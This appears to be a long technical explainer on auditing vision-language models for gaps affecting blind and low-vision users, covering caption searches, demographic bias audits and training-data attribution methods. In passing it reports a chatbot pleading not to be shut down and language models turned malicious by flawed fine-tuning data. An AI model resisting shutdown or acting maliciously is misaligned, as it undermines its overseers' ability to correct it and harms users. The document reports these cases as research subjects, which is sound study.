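People also make mistakes when they interpret a slice. Yan and colleagues cite research in which experts gave inconsistent or biased explanations of the same kind of evidence. Someone who sees eight failed questions about medicine bottles may conclude that the model can't read medical words, when the curve of the bottle, the small print or the shiny plastic could just as well be the cause.

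To check whether the model really does worse on the slice, the auditor should write down the slice's description, collect new examples that fit it without looking at the model's answers, and only then run the model. Testing again on the same questions cannot show this, because the program chose them for their errors. In the invented case above, the error rate of each false slice would fall back to about 20% on new questions. With 100 new questions per slice, a false slice would have about a 1% chance of still producing 30 or more errors, so on average fewer than one of the 32 would do so.

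The new examples also need a comparison group that differs only in the suspected cause. For the medicine bottles, the auditor could test the model on a label on the bottle, on the same label peeled off and laid flat, and on a label with ordinary words on the same bottle. If the slice came from BLV users' photographs, BLV users should take the new ones too. A sighted tester would probably turn the bottle until the text faced the camera, and the problem might disappear.

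## Searching the training data for the cause of a gap

After confirming on fresh examples that a model fails a particular group, an auditor needs to find out why. The easiest place to start is a data audit, which means counting and inspecting what a training set contains, without examining the inside of any model. An auditor with access to the data can do much of this with a text search and no training runs. The auditor may find that captions hardly ever mention white canes, but it is harder to establish whether this is why the model fails on them.

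*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) traced one gap in the image-text model CLIP from users' photographs to training captions. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder learn from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar numbers. To identify an object, CLIP compares the picture with each name on a list and picks the closest match, so it needs no labelled examples. Many later systems reuse its encoders and may inherit its weaknesses.

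### From the photographs to the objects in them

Massiceti and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP of different sizes, trained on between 1.4 million and 3.8 billion image-text pairs. Two of their four test sets came from blind and low-vision (BLV) users. ORBIT consists of phone videos in which 67 people filmed 486 objects, and the VizWiz set has 8,900 labelled images. The other two, COCO and Open Images, contain photographs from the web. The researchers drew the same number of tasks from each dataset, with the same number of possible objects and test images per task.

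CLIP's gap on the BLV users' images averaged 15 points across versions, from 6.7 points for the largest, trained on LAION-2B, to 22.8 points for a small one trained on 14 million pairs.

The gap in this comparison could have several causes, because the BLV users photographed different things under different conditions, and CLIP had different names to choose from. Massiceti and colleagues therefore compared objects within ORBIT, where BLV users had filmed everything. Three annotators sorted the objects into everyday ones, such as keys, and "disability objects" that assist BLV people, such as dog leads. They also marked the disability objects that only BLV people use, such as guide canes. In each task CLIP had to pick the right name from 20, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The 19 wrong names always belonged to everyday objects.

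| Object | Filmed alone | Filmed among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| All disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Objects that only BLV people use | 36.5% | 22.6% |

The gap between everyday objects and all disability objects is 17.1 points when the object is alone and 25.1 points when it is among other objects. Braille note-takers, talking-book players and liquid level indicators scored lowest. The sorting was rough, since two white canes ended up on the everyday list and hearing aids on the list of things only blind and low-vision people use. The misplaced canes would, if anything, make the gap look smaller.

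### Poor photographs or unfamiliar objects

BLV users' pictures are more often blurred, dark or partly covered, and this could have explained the low scores. To separate the two causes, Massiceti and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α₁ + β₁X + α₂D + β₂DX

Here p is the probability that CLIP names the object correctly. X records which quality problems the picture has, and D is 1 for an object that only BLV people use and 0 for any other. β₁ measures the effect of a quality problem, α₂ the effect of the type of object, and β₂ any extra effect when the two occur together. The results were converted into average changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

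| Quality problem | ORBIT | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | −11 | −1 |
| Rotated or unusual viewpoint | −9 | −8 |
| Object partly covered | −9 | −14 |
| Too dark or too bright | −23 | −8 |

With picture quality held constant, accuracy was still 29 points lower for objects that only BLV people use. Poor photographs did not create this gap, since covering part of the object lowered accuracy by 7 points for BLV objects and 9 points for other objects. Overexposure was the only flaw that lowered accuracy more for BLV objects. An application that helped users hold the camera steady would probably improve its answers about both keys and canes, but its answers about canes would still be much less accurate.

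In the regression, bad framing appeared to raise accuracy in ORBIT, though it lowered accuracy in VizWiz. The ORBIT participants had started each video close to the object and then moved away, so the badly framed pictures were also close-ups, which are easier. The method also treats some 94,000 frames as independent, although they come from at most 67 people, which makes its estimates look more certain than they are.

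### Counting mentions in captions

Massiceti and colleagues then searched the captions of LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B, three public collections used to train CLIP models. They did it in four steps.

1. Extract every noun phrase that names a physical object, such as "green park bench".
2. Put similar ORBIT objects into groups and list search terms for each. The terms for guide canes include "symbol cane" and "mobility cane".
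3. Count how often the search terms appear in the noun phrases.
4. Divide the count by the number of search terms, which was 312 for everyday objects and 222 for disability objects.

For LAION-2B the calculation is

everyday objects: 1,550,043 ÷ 312 ≈ 4,968 mentions per term

disability objects: 70,939 ÷ 222 ≈ 319.5 mentions per term

4,968 ÷ 319.5 ≈ 15.5

Massiceti and colleagues give this ratio as 15.6. The same calculation gives about 16.5 for each of the other two collections.

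The ratio is less reliable than it looks because some of the search terms are too broad. Of the 70,939 mentions of disability objects, 68,169 belong to the group for glasses, whose search terms include "glass", "frame" and "optical", so a glass vase or a picture frame counts as a disability object. The other 12 groups have 2,770 mentions in total, including 79 for guide canes, 8 for Braille readers and 2 for digital book readers. The search terms for everyday objects are also too broad. For example, "fruit" counts as a mention of bananas.

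Dividing by the number of terms also skews the comparison, because a term that nobody uses, such as "inhalant delivery system", adds no mentions but lowers the average. The researchers gave each everyday group two terms but each disability group four to 16, because the first searches found so little. Counting mentions per group of objects avoids this problem. Everyday objects then have only 1.8 times as many mentions as disability objects in LAION-2B, but 43 times as many if the glasses group is left out. Canes and Braille devices are clearly scarce, but a single ratio for all disability objects depends heavily on the auditor's choice of search terms.

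The number of mentions also depends on whether a repeated phrase is counted each time. LAION-2B has seven times as many noun phrases as LAION-400M but only 3.8 times as many different ones. Its count of disability objects is 3.9 times as high, so the program probably counted different phrases. If so, the 79 mentions of guide canes are 79 different phrases, some of which could appear in many captions. An auditor should report both counts, since total occurrences measure how often an object's name appears in the training data and different phrases measure how varied the descriptions are.

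CLIP was 7.1 points less accurate when a description gave an object's material ("plastic cup") than when it gave its colour ("yellow mug"). This matters for blind and low-vision users, who often describe things by touch. A similar search of the captions helped to explain the gap, as they mention colours about four times as often per word as materials.

A caption search can't count things that the captions don't mention. For example, a photograph of a woman with a white cane may be captioned "Oxford Street at Christmas". CLIP could learn what a cane looks like from this photograph, but it couldn't learn the word for it from the caption.

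### Does the shortage cause the errors?

When a model fails on objects that are rare in its training data, the rarity may not be the cause. Some assistive devices are small or resemble other gadgets, and some have misleading names. When Massiceti and colleagues asked DALL-E 2, an image generator that uses CLIP, for a "Victor Reader Stream", a talking-book player, it drew books and rivers. A model might do poorly on such objects even if captions mentioned them as often as they mention mugs.

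CLIP versions trained on more data were generally more accurate, but the accuracy gap between disability objects and everyday objects stayed roughly constant. We would expect this if larger web collections contain much the same proportions of everything, as the caption counts suggest. Developers therefore cannot rely on collecting more web data to close the gap.

Massiceti and colleagues tried a remedy that gives a better clue to the cause. They took five pictures of each object and averaged their embeddings from CLIP's image encoder. They then matched each new picture to the object whose average was nearest to the picture's own embedding, without using the text encoder.

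| | Disability objects | Everyday objects | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed alone, names only | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 |
| Filmed alone, five pictures | 86.2% | 88.3% | 2.1 |
| Among other things, names only | 25.8% | 50.9% | 25.1 |
| Among other things, five pictures | 54.5% | 69.1% | 14.6 |

The gap almost disappeared for objects filmed alone. The image encoder could evidently already tell the devices apart, so CLIP's main difficulty was probably connecting them with their names, which fits a shortage of captions. Replacing the bare names with descriptions written by GPT-4 also cut the gap for these objects, to between 7 and 9 points.

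A large gap remained in cluttered scenes, which are closer to real use, and using up to 40 pictures per object made little difference there. The method also worked much less well for versions of CLIP trained on fewer than 100 million pairs. Someone also has to supply the five pictures, which is reasonable for a person's own cane but not for every product in a shop.

The most direct way to test a suspected shortage of training data is to add the missing data and see whether the failure goes away. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) did this for Braille. The researchers asked eight multimodal models to transcribe pictures of Braille sentences, and scored the results from 0 to 100 by how closely the characters and words matched the correct text. Qwen2-VL scored 73.8, and the other seven scored below 10.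 The researchers then trained one of those seven, Llama 3.2 Vision, on Braille examples, and its score rose from 8.5 to as much as 86.4. Most of the improvement came within the first 30,000 examples.

The model was therefore able to learn Braille, and its original training data probably contained too little of it. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because extra training can sometimes fix a weakness that had a different cause. The pictures were also computer-generated, so the result may not fully carry over to photographs of raised dots on paper.

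### The same gap in newer models

Karamolegkou and colleagues also used ORBIT to test seven open models that accept video. The models correctly identified everyday objects 52% to 70% of the time and assistive objects 21% to 44% of the time, with a gap of 21 to 35 points for each model. These figures are not directly comparable with those for CLIP, because the models had to name the object without a list to choose from and another language model marked the answers. The test also included only 156 clips of assistive objects. Still, the gap clearly persisted after CLIP. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than these and may well have narrowed it.

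Finding the right data in a training set does not guarantee that the model serves users well either. On VizWiz questions in English, the two models trained on VizWiz scored 75.6% and 72.2%, while seven others scored between 40% and 65%. When Karamolegkou and colleagues translated the questions into 34 other languages, the scores of those two models fell to 16.9% and 30.7%, partly because they kept answering in English. An auditor who found VizWiz in the training data and saw only the English scores would have concluded that the models served blind users well.

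### Gender and race in visual questions

A search can look for gender and racial bias as well as missing objects. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, audited the questions and answers in VQA v2, Visual Genome, Visual7W, GQA and OK-VQA, a smaller dataset whose questions require outside knowledge. They used word lists to select questions. A question counted as being about women if it contained a word such as "woman", "girl" or "she" and no word for men, and vice versa. For race, they took every question containing the word "race" or "ethnicity".

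Questions about men were about twice as common as questions about women in all five datasets. The ratio was 1.7 even in GQA, where a program generated the questions. The imbalance probably came from the images, since all five datasets use images from COCO, which has more than twice as many of men as of women. New instructions for question writers would therefore not have removed the imbalance.

The answers differed as well. To compare them fairly, Hirota and colleagues corrected for the larger number of questions about men. If an answer occurs m times for men and w times for women, and there are r times as many questions about men, its score is

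m ÷ (m + r × w)

A score of 0.5 means no skew, and 1 means that the answer occurs only for men. In VQA v2, "skateboarding" is the answer to 835 questions about men and 60 about women, and r is 2.05, so the score is 835 ÷ (835 + 2.05 × 60), or 0.87. Other sports were also skewed towards men, while "blonde" made up about four times as large a share of the answers about women as of those about men.

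These figures show what a model could gain by guessing. They do not show how far the dataset departs from reality, because nobody knows what share of the world's skateboarders are women. Manjunatha and colleagues mined rules from a model trained on VQA v2 and found several sports linked to men and none to women, as one would expect if the model had learned the skew in these figures.

Questions about race were rare, with 799 in VQA v2 and 619 in Visual Genome. In VQA v2, "White" or "Caucasian" was the answer 3.45 times as often as "Black" or "African". The word search also picked up some questions by mistake, such as those about horse races, so the researchers had to remove the answer "horse".

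They also read more than 300 questions from each dataset. Annotators answered "men", "hair" and "shopping" when asked what two women in a photograph were talking about. One annotator answered "flirt" when asked what a woman holding a camera in front of a mirror was doing. Another gave a person's race as white when only fingertips were visible. In most such cases the picture did not contain the answer, so annotators relied on stereotypes. VQA v2 and OK-VQA made this more likely by having one person write the question and others answer it.

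Hirota and colleagues found no harmful examples in GQA or in Visual7W, where reviewers had removed questions that could not be answered from the picture. But when a random sample of 300 contains none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Among the GQA questions about men and women that they had selected, that would be as many as 4,700 harmful examples.

### Labelling people in web images

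Web collections are too large to check by hand, and their captions often do not mention who is in the picture. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) therefore used the images to label the people in them. After a detection program found the people, three multimodal models labelled a sample of them by perceived gender and by perceived race or ethnicity. The researchers trained classifiers mainly on the labels that all three models agreed on, then used the classifiers to label about 200 million people in 108 million images.

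Both the race labels and people's judgements of race are uncertain. The classifier agreed with human annotators at 0.64, and two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The labels also record only how someone looks to others, which may not match how they identify.

Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and checked who appeared in the matching pictures. Compared with their share of the whole collection, men appeared 57% more often, people perceived as Black 51% more often and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often. People perceived as White appeared 22% less often.

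They then asked how well such patterns predict a model's behaviour. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they took the captions that contained the word and whose images showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. For CLIP models trained on the collection, they measured how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men:

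d = (mean similarity to women − mean similarity to men) ÷ standard deviation of all the similarities

If the model had simply reproduced the associations in its training data, words that mostly accompany women in the captions should also have a high d. For one CLIP model, a straight line fitted to the results accounted for 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation between words, depending on which pictures of people were used. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the measure was how often the person it drew for each word was a woman, and the line accounted for 63% and 64% of the variation.

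The 60% to 70% figure measures how well the data predicts which words lean further towards women or men than others, not how much of the models' bias the data caused. A model that doubled every imbalance in its data would still fit a straight line perfectly, so the fit can be good even when a model greatly amplifies the imbalances.

The fit also does not show that LAION-400M in particular caused the bias. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a different collection, yet the counts from LAION-400M predicted their bias about as well. Web collections seem to share many of the same associations. Establishing a cause would require rebalancing the data and training a model from scratch, which Girrbach and colleagues did not do. Their results on race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not perceived as White.

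### Larger and cleaner collections

Another way to study the effect of data is to compare many existing models. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models. One of their tests, UrbanCars, shows city and country cars against matching or misleading backgrounds, next to matching or misleading objects such as a traffic light or a cow. They recorded each model's accuracy on the combination of car, background and object, out of eight, that it handled worst.

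This worst-group accuracy was almost uncorrelated with model size (0.05) but moderately correlated with training set size (0.41). In 26 comparisons where only the model's size changed, the larger models scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, a standard test of recognition, but 4.2 points lower on the worst group in UrbanCars. Cleaner data seemed to help, as models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size, although the models may also have differed in design.

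The benefit of more data is consistent with what Massiceti and colleagues found. If accuracy rises equally for every group, the worst-served group does better but the gap stays the same.

However, filtering can make other biases worse. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely 131 CLIP models associated social groups with pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. The choice of training set predicted these associations better than the model's design or size did. Models tended to show stronger bias when developers had filtered their training data to improve test scores, especially when a neural network did the filtering.

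The two studies measure different things, so a filter could help a model ignore backgrounds while strengthening its social associations. Filtering might also remove data that BLV users need. A common method keeps only the pairs that an existing CLIP model scores as a good match between picture and caption. If that model does not recognise a Braille display, the filter may discard correctly captioned pictures of one. An auditor with access to the data before and after filtering should count how often rare objects appear in each version.

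The clearest way to compare training sets is to keep everything else about the model the same. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) used pairs of CLIP models with the same design, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on the English-language LAION-2B, and tested them on portraits of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender. Few organisations train the same model on different public datasets, so such pairs are rare.

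### Training sets that outsiders cannot search

All these audits require the training data to be public, and for most widely used models it isn't. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the list of companies and the criteria had also changed. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a good VizWiz score comes from training on VizWiz.

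Publishing a model's weights does not solve this. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release models that anyone can download, but the three companies averaged only 30 points. Several other developers used Alibaba's Qwen models to write captions for their training sets. An outsider can search those captions where the developers publish them, but cannot search the data used to train Qwen to describe pictures.

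Regulators may get further. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the information companies give regulators may not become public.

An auditor without access to the training data can search a public collection instead. The Stable Diffusion result suggests that this can work for common associations between words and gender. It is riskier for rare objects, because a developer may have bought or commissioned pictures of things that the web lacks. The auditor can also send the developer a list of search terms and ask for the counts. Some of the terms should come from BLV users, who know what they call their own equipment. Along with the counts, the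 developer should return a random sample of the matching images and captions, so that the auditor can quickly check for false matches, such as picture frames counted as glasses.

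## Estimating which training examples produced an answer

Training-data attribution tries to estimate which training examples led a model to a particular answer, such as calling a white cane an umbrella. Counting captions can show that the training set rarely mentions white canes, but it cannot trace that error to specific examples. Unlike a data audit, attribution requires the model's weights and a lot of computing time as well as the training data.

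A training example's contribution to an answer is how much the answer would change if the developer had left that example out of training. Suppose the model gives "umbrella" a probability of 70%, and a copy trained without one captioned photograph gives it 60%. The photograph contributed 10 percentage points. *GUDA* (2026), which studies image generators, applies the same definition to whole groups of examples, such as everything in one artistic style. It compares a model trained on all the data with one trained without the group.

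### Why retraining for every example is impractical

FineVision contains 24 million samples, so measuring each one's contribution exactly, by retraining the model without it, would take 24 million training runs. The auditor would actually need several runs per sample to separate its effect from chance, because two runs on identical data produce slightly different models if their random starting points differ. Removing one sample at a time also misses the combined effect of duplicates. If a training set contains 1,000 near-copies of a caption, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, though together they may determine the answer.

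A method called datamodels takes less computation. It trains models on many random subsets of the data, then fits a score to each example so that adding up the scores of the examples in a subset predicts the resulting model's output. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats datamodels as the standard to match because their predictions are accurate. But datamodels can require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large multimodal model.

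### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example from calculations on a single trained model. Training chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss over N examples:

R(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

The gradient of R is zero at the minimum, θ\*, so the training examples' gradients cancel out. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) describes how the minimum changes when one example z gets a small extra weight ε.

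1. **Gradient of the example.** The extra weight adds a pull of ε∇L(z, θ\*), where ∇L is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the loss on z fastest.
2. **Curvature.** The other examples resist this pull. Close to the minimum, their resistance is roughly H(θ − θ\*), where the matrix H records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The parameters settle where the two forces cancel, at θ − θ\* ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ\*).
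3. **Gradient of the target.** Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the model's score for "umbrella". Multiplying the movement of the parameters by ∇f gives the change in f.

Removing an example means taking away its weight of 1/N, so ε = −1/N and

change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

A small example shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the training data is five answers, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the model is a single number θ fitted with the loss ½(θ − y)². The best fit is the mean, 0.8. The gradient for an answer y is 0.8 − y, and the curvature is 1. The target is θ itself, so its gradient is also 1. The formula predicts that removing y changes the fit by (0.8 − y) ÷ 5.

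| Removed | Predicted fit | True fit |
|---|---|---|
| The 0 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| One of the 1s | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| All four 1s | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The prediction has the right direction each time and is close for single answers. The true change from removing one answer is (0.8 − y) ÷ 4, because only four answers remain, while the formula measures the curvature with all five present. Among a million examples, this error would be negligible for any one of them, but not for large groups. In the last row, applying the four predicted changes together gives an estimate of 0.64, when the only answer left is 0.

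Neural networks cause more serious problems because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions often match real retraining poorly for these reasons. The functions instead estimate how the finished model would change if someone trained it slightly further on an example while keeping its weights and other outputs close to their present values. This local estimate probably misses cases where an example helped the model learn an entirely new skill.

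### What EK-FAC and TRAK approximate

The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries, making it too large to store or invert.

EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, treats the layers of the network as independent. Within each layer, it builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the strength of the curvature in each direction. For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, this replaces 16 trillion entries with about 12 million. EK-FAC made influence functions usable on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, and was about as accurate as an older method that took far longer. But Grosse and colleagues measured accuracy against the local nudge described above, and did not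 test how well that nudge matches retraining.

EK-FAC still requires a lot of computation, because the auditor needs the gradient of every training example under consideration. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training text. To save time, they sometimes considered only passages that shared distinctive words with the question, which can exclude influential passages that use other words.

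TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, takes a different route:

1. Treat the model as linear around its trained parameters, so that each example reduces to its gradient.
2. Multiply the gradients by a random matrix, which shortens them drastically but roughly preserves how similar any two of them are.
3. Apply a known formula for leaving one example out of a logistic regression.
4. Repeat this for several models trained on random parts of the data, and average the results.
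5. Set the smallest scores to zero.

On small image and text classifiers, TRAK predicted the effects of changing the training data about as well as datamodels did, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster. Park and colleagues tested the predictions by training five models on each of 100 random halves of the data. They checked whether the summed scores of the examples in each half correctly ranked the models' actual outputs. This is a good test because it compares attribution with retraining, but it takes 500 training runs, and step 4 adds more.

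The results also depend on which layers' gradients are used. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, trained an image generator on pictures with a known subject, style or background, and checked which layers' gradients could be used to find the matching pictures. Earlier layers were best for style, and certain attention components were best for background. Grosse and colleagues used only one type of layer, so their rankings might have been different with other types.

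### Similar examples are not always influential

A similarity search takes much less computation. It represents the question and every training example as lists of numbers and returns the examples whose lists are closest to the question's. Text matching, which looks for shared words, takes even less. For the cane that the model called an umbrella, either method would probably find pictures or captions of canes and umbrellas. Neither estimates whether training on those examples changed the answer. The model may have learned nothing from a very similar picture because it had already trained on thousands like it. Park and colleagues found that similarity between a model's internal representations could not usefully predict the effect of changing the training data.

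Text matching does work for a different task, finding where the training data states a fact. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which simple word matching rivalled or beat influence-based methods at this. Text matching is less suitable for explaining how larger models behave. When Grosse and colleagues traced a chatbot's plea not to be shut down, the 20 most influential passages for a model with 810 million parameters merely shared short strings of words with the plea. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with it but had related themes, such as a man struggling to survive in a desert.

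A passage had a marked influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. A search for the words alone would have counted both orders equally.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets each and used every method to score 1,000 training documents. Rankings from different families had little in common, and those from gradients and embeddings were almost unrelated. Even within a family, the rankings often agreed only moderately.

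Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family, and between families it exceeded 65% only for word overlap paired with embeddings. The test is rather forgiving because it fits a separate weight for each question and allows that weight to be negative. A method that ranks documents in exactly the reverse order therefore counts as perfectly predictable, although a reversed ranking could lead an auditor to delete the wrong examples.

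Repeated instructions caused some of the disagreement. Word-overlap methods often matched documents because they contained the same stock prompt, while gradient and embedding methods tended to group documents with a similar task or style of answer. The stock phrasings that FineVision's developers added to their questions could mislead a text search in the same way, so an auditor should strip them before searching. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to test which method was right. If two methods give different lists, the auditor has to remove examples and retrain to find out which list is right.

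### Tracing a behaviour instead of one answer

Suppose a thumb covers the expiry date in a photograph, and the model still gives the date as 12 March. An influence function for this answer may identify training examples that mention 12 March, but the auditor wants the examples that trained the model to give dates that are not visible.

Kowal and colleagues address this by changing the target. They first find a direction v in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a behaviour. They then replace the score for a particular answer with the strength of the activations a(x) in that direction:

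f = v · a(x)

The rest of the influence calculation stays the same.

The experiments used text models from the Qwen and Llama families, fine-tuned on four datasets in which half the examples were flawed, for instance by giving bad medical advice. Such training can make a model malicious on unrelated questions too. Concept Influence ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction. Retraining without the highest-ranked examples made the models less malicious, as rated by another language model, and training only on those examples had the opposite effect. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

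The method is no faster than ordinary influence functions, though. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161, and neither figure includes preparing the curvature. A simple shortcut, which measures only how strongly each example activates the direction, took 57 seconds. On a real collection of assistant conversations, a model trained on only the 5% of the data that the shortcut rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and its malice score was about 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. But the shortcut sometimes failed completely on a dataset of faulty maths solutions, because it checks only for resemblance and those examples do not look malicious.

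These experiments used only text. For the covered date, an auditor could look for a direction by comparing a multimodal model's activations when it makes up a date with its activations when it responds that the date isn't visible.

### Tracing an answer to parts of a picture

Attribution usually treats a training example as a single unit. If an influential example shows a medicine bottle on a wooden table, the auditor cannot tell whether the bottle or the table affected the answer. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a method that divides an example's influence among concepts, phrases and image regions.

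They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, on GQA, chest X-rays, and captions for photographs that blind people took for VizWiz. They inserted a sparse autoencoder into a middle layer of each model. It represents the activity at each word or image patch as a combination of at most 128 of 8,192 features. They trained it so that each feature tends to cover a compact part of the picture and respond to the phrase that describes that part.

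MOSAIC then estimates the influence of a training example with EK-FAC and calculates how sensitive the estimate is to each feature. If r is a feature's activity at one word or patch and P is the curvature-adjusted product of the two gradients, the feature's share there is

−r × ∂P/∂r

Adding up these shares over a phrase or a region gives the amount it contributed to the example's influence. For one VizWiz photograph of medicine, the influential training examples included cough medicine and similar containers. The features separated the bottle from the wooden surface beneath it.

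To check that the features matter, Yao and colleagues removed the 256 with the highest influence scores. This changed 38.3% of Gemma's answers on GQA, while removing the 256 most active features changed 8.3%. This is good evidence that the ranking finds features the model relies on. But the experiment didn't test whether the method identifies the right training examples, because it removed features from the model without changing the training data. The researchers mention validation against retraining as future work.

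They also repeated the attribution without the images. The rankings of training examples with and without the image had correlations between −0.56 and −0.80. This is probably mainly because the two rankings contained different examples, not because removing the image nearly reversed the order. MOSAIC first picks a shortlist of candidate examples for each question, and the shortlists with and without the image hardly overlapped. The correlation covers every example on either list. If an example scores zero on a list it is missing from, two equally long lists with nothing in common would have a correlation of about −0.86, regardless of how each list was ordered.

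On average, the lists made with and without the image shared at most 7% of their top eight examples. Among the examples on both lists, the correlation was positive in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and as high as 0.85. The image therefore changes which examples are selected much more than it reverses their order. An auditor who runs attribution on only the text of a visual question will get a largely different list from one who includes the image.

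The choice of curvature estimate can also change the list. Before settling on EK-FAC, Yao and colleagues tried a standard iterative method, and its top-ten lists after 10 steps and after 160 steps had no examples in common. Their models had about 2 billion parameters, close to the limit of what one graphics processor could handle. They also traced answers only to the fine-tuning data, so they did not measure any influence from the captions used in Qwen's and Gemma's earlier training.

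### From one answer to a group gap

A list of influential examples for one wrong answer may reflect an accident. To explain a group gap, the auditor has to combine the scores for many questions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, do this by adding up an example's influence on everyone in a group G:

S(z, G) = Σ ∇L(zⱼ, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*), summed over all zⱼ in G

A negative total means that removing z should lower the group's loss. The auditor can add up the group's gradients first and then apply the inverse curvature once for the whole group, which saves a lot of computation. If the groups differ in size, it is better to divide each total by the group's number of questions so that the larger group doesn't dominate.

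Subtracting one group's score from the other's shows how an example affects the gap, but this can mislead. Suppose removing an example would raise the average loss by 1 unit for blind users and by 3 units for sighted users. The gap in loss would shrink by 2 units, but the model would get worse for both groups. Yang and colleagues limit this harm by restricting how much overall performance may fall. An auditor should also report both groups' accuracy before and after removal, and give priority to examples whose removal helps the poorly served group.

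The full check has six steps.

1. Divide the poorly served group's questions into one part for calculating scores and another for the final test.
2. Add up each training example's influence over the group's errors in the first part. Do the same for the questions the model answered correctly, since removing an example may fix some answers and spoil others.
3. Inspect the highest-ranked examples for wrong answers, misleading captions or a shared source.
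4. Remove these examples or give them less weight, and retrain the model several times with different random starting points.
5. Remove the same number of random examples and retrain just as often. If most of the highest-ranked examples come from one dataset, draw the random ones from that dataset too.
6. Compare both groups' accuracy on the second part of the questions.

Without the random removals, the auditor might credit attribution with an improvement that came from using less data or less of one dataset. Retraining also guards against the error in the tiny case above, where adding up separate influences badly underestimated the effect of removing all four 1s. *GUDA* approximates retraining for large groups of examples with less computation. It uses unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the group.

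### Studies that reduced a gap this way

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) carried out most of this procedure on image and text classifiers in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*. In one task, a model classified faces as young or old, and young women and old men were over-represented in the training data. They calculated TRAK scores, averaged them within each group, and gave more weight to groups with a higher loss. Then they removed every training example with a negative combined score and retrained the model. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group it served worst. It also includes a simpler remedy for comparison, which is to cut all groups to equal size.

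| Task | Original data | After removing harmful examples | After equalising group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young or old face | 56.7% | 75.6% | 68.5% |
| Blond hair or not | 45.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Land bird or waterbird | 57.9% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Relation between two sentences | 67.2% | 76.0% | 67.8% |

The sentence task is MultiNLI, where many of the contradictions can be identified by their negation words. Removing examples chosen by attribution beat equalising group sizes on all four tasks, though by less than 2 points on two of them. It also needs group labels only for a small validation set, while equalising needs them for all the training data. For the faces, removing about 10,000 of the 50,000 training examples was enough, whereas equalising the groups meant discarding 30,000. Jain and colleagues also found that, on this task, attribution raised the worst group's accuracy more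 efficiently than random removal.

Inspecting the removed faces suggested that wrong labels were a cause. The most harmful examples included people labelled as young with grey hair, but many of these labels were wrong, and some of the people had platinum blond hair. When Jain and colleagues removed the five most harmful categories entirely, accuracy for the worst group rose to 68.4%. That is about three fifths of the improvement from removing examples by their individual scores, so the categories explain much but not all of the problem.

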